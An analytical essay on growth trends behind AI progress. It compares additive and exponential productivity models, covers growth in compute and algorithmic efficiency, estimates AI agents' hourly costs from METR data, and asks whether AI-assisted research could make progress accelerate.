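Economists disagree even about the shape of technological progress across whole economies. They measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that capital and labour do not account for. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that an additive model, in which TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, describes TFP better than an exponential model across many countries and periods, including the United States since the Second World War. For the more distant past, he finds that TFP follows a series of straight lines, with the slope changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reanalyse the American data with a Bayesian method, which gives each model a prior probability and updates it using the data. They find that the additive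 model ends up more probable even when its prior probability is low.

Slow growth makes this distinction hard to draw. If productivity grows by 1% a year for 70 years, it doubles, and a straight line through the same end points is never more than about 6% above the exponential. If both continued for another 70 years, the exponential would end a third higher than the line. The breaks add to the difficulty, because a series of ever steeper lines can follow an exponential closely, and the additive model doesn't predict when the next break will come.

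Critics question whether TFP measures technology. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out that economists calculate TFP as a residual rather than measuring it directly, so it also includes errors in the figures for capital and labour. *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* adds that TFP can stay the same while technology changes. Neither objection shows that growth is exponential, but both are reasons not to apply Philippon's result to a specific technology. Chip density, for example, doubled every two years during decades in which he finds that American TFP rose linearly.

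Linear TFP growth would also leave the puzzle in Bloom's data unsolved. If research effort grows exponentially while TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, returns to effort are logarithmic. But himaginary (2022) notes in *Additive Growth*, a blog post on Philippon's paper, that in many growth models any number of people can use the same idea at once. In those models, a growing number of researchers should make growth accelerate, whether it starts out linear or exponential.

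### Inputs to AI

Cunningham collects growth estimates for the main inputs to AI.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months | From 2010, estimated in 2024 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months | From 2022, estimated in 2026 |
| Staff at leading developers | 2- to 3-fold | 8 to 12 months | 2023 to 2025 |

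All three estimates show exponential growth over the periods they cover, but only the one for chips extends into 2026. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* takes the same seven-month doubling time from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent measurement. Data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, and outsiders can't confirm that it still grows four- to fivefold a year.

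Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only if developers run each training job for longer or give it a larger share of the chips. At the rates in the table, the product of run length and chip share would have to rise by roughly 20% to 50% a year. OpenAI had room for this in 2024, when final training runs used only about 10% of its research and development compute. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

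Money is harder to track. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic, but outside investors finance most of their spending. Estimates of research spending on compute exist for several developers but don't yet form a series over time. Even a good series would need adjusting for prices:

growth of research effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

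Suppose spending triples in a year, with a third going to salaries that rise 5% and the rest to compute whose price falls 30%. Research effort then grows about 3.7-fold. Ignoring the price change would understate that growth and make the returns to research effort look too high.

Cunningham names power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on further compute growth. Local opposition is already an obstacle, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years total $85 billion. These cancellations are not yet a sign of a slowdown, because the latest estimate for chips still shows a doubling every seven months.

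### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it also counts improvements in how developers use their hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given result. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Other estimates vary widely. The usual figure for pretraining alone is threefold a year. For all stages of development combined, one estimate from 2025 is 3.5-fold a year and one from 2026 is tenfold. Forethought chooses a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, as a compromise between slower gains in training and faster falls in the cost of running a model. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also contribute to those falls in cost.

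The choice among these figures changes the inferred returns. The table assumes that physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months. The elasticity is the horizon's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effective compute.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Elasticity of the horizon | Horizon doubling time if physical compute stops growing |
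|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.75-fold | 0.62 | 33 months |
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 0.46 | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 45-fold | 0.31 | 12 months |

Faster efficiency growth implies lower returns to effective compute, because a larger input produced the same output. It also implies that progress would slow less if physical compute stopped growing, because algorithms accounted for more of the growth in effective compute. The last column assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute for experiments, which is doubtful.

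Researchers usually calculate efficiency as a residual, like TFP. It is the part of the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. This method assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models but 2.5-fold at the largest scale.

Cunningham shows the danger with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T training compute and C capability, with

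C = min(A, T) × T

If researchers already have better algorithms (A) than their compute (T) can exploit, A is larger than T and capability (C) equals T². Ten times the compute then raises capability 100-fold. An analyst who assumes that C = A × T would attribute one factor of ten to compute and the other to better algorithms. The analyst would also expect algorithms to keep raising capability if compute stopped growing, but capability would stop growing too. A milder explanation is that researchers developed algorithms for large scales because they expected more compute, and would look for other kinds of algorithms if compute stopped growing.

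### What agents cost per hour of work

Developers also spend compute each time a system performs a task. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, may handle longer tasks partly because it runs a larger model for longer. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), notes that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset part of this. He therefore asks how the "hourly" cost has changed:

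hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

An agent's time horizon is measured in the hours a human would need for the same work. If cost and horizon both triple each year, the cost per human hour stays the same. If cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

METR's total spending on each model can't be used to answer the question, because METR keeps running a model until its performance has clearly levelled off, sometimes far longer than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He describes the sweet spot as the point where marginal returns begin to diminish, but on an S-shaped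 curve they begin to diminish before that point.

At the task lengths where they are most cost-effective, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. This is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. On 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour. Half of those attempts fail, so each completed task costs at least twice as much as each attempt.

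Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. It is better evidence that models with longer horizons cost more per hour at a given time, because he compares a few models and doesn't plot cost against release date. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a longer horizon, but its lowest hourly cost was the same. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were also estimates, possibly several times too high. Some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only at the last moment. Ord lists most of these limits and suggests that METR repeat the analysis with more models.

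If hourly costs at the frontier rise, practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. If those costs double every year while the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year, the wait before a new ability becomes affordable will lengthen by 3.6 months each year.

Ord's comparison with wages treats a two-hour task as worth exactly twice a one-hour task. One reply is that longer tasks may be worth more per hour, because an agent that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that needs someone to divide up the work. This reply doesn't include a measurement of value per task.

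The cost of human work is also uncertain. In METR's test on speeding up the training of a small language model, each 1% of speed-up took an estimated 16 hours or so of human work, or roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so counting only the successful ideas would make human work look much cheaper than it is.

### AI as an addition to research effort

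AI systems that do research could make research effort grow faster than the number of researchers. Their use in research rose steeply in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

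Cunningham measures growth in total research effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. While AI's share is small, even very rapid growth in AI input adds little to the total. A share that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, but no public data show what AI's share is now.

Cunningham also estimates how strongly more capable AI would have to raise research effort for progress to keep accelerating without growth in any outside input. The condition is

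return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham assumes that both tripled each year, so this term is 1. The third term is about 6.5, because models gain about 6.5 points on the ECI for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

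For recent models, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of roughly 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. The survey accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it only loosely matches Opus 4.8's score, and Cunningham thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported to METR instead gives 2% to 4% per point.

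The threshold also depends on the disputed efficiency estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to 7%, and 9% would be enough for acceleration. But faster efficiency growth also implies that each unit of effective compute had less effect. After correcting for this, with physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 11%. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose". Cunningham also expects the response of research effort to be increasing, so an average over past models may understate the effect of the next one.

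Forethought estimates the return to software research for a time when AI systems do all of it. It starts from records of algorithmic efficiency and measures effort by the number of researchers. In image recognition, each doubling of cumulative research came with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency (range 0.8 to 2.4). Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then allows up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, and about the same again for new abilities, which gives a return of 1 to 4.

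If hardware were fixed, compute for experiments would stop growing, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. Progress accelerates only if the value is above 1, and the central estimate exceeds 1 only with the upward adjustments. Without them, halving the image-recognition figure to account for fixed hardware gives 0.7.

In an August 2025 METR study, before the use of coding agents surged, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 8%.
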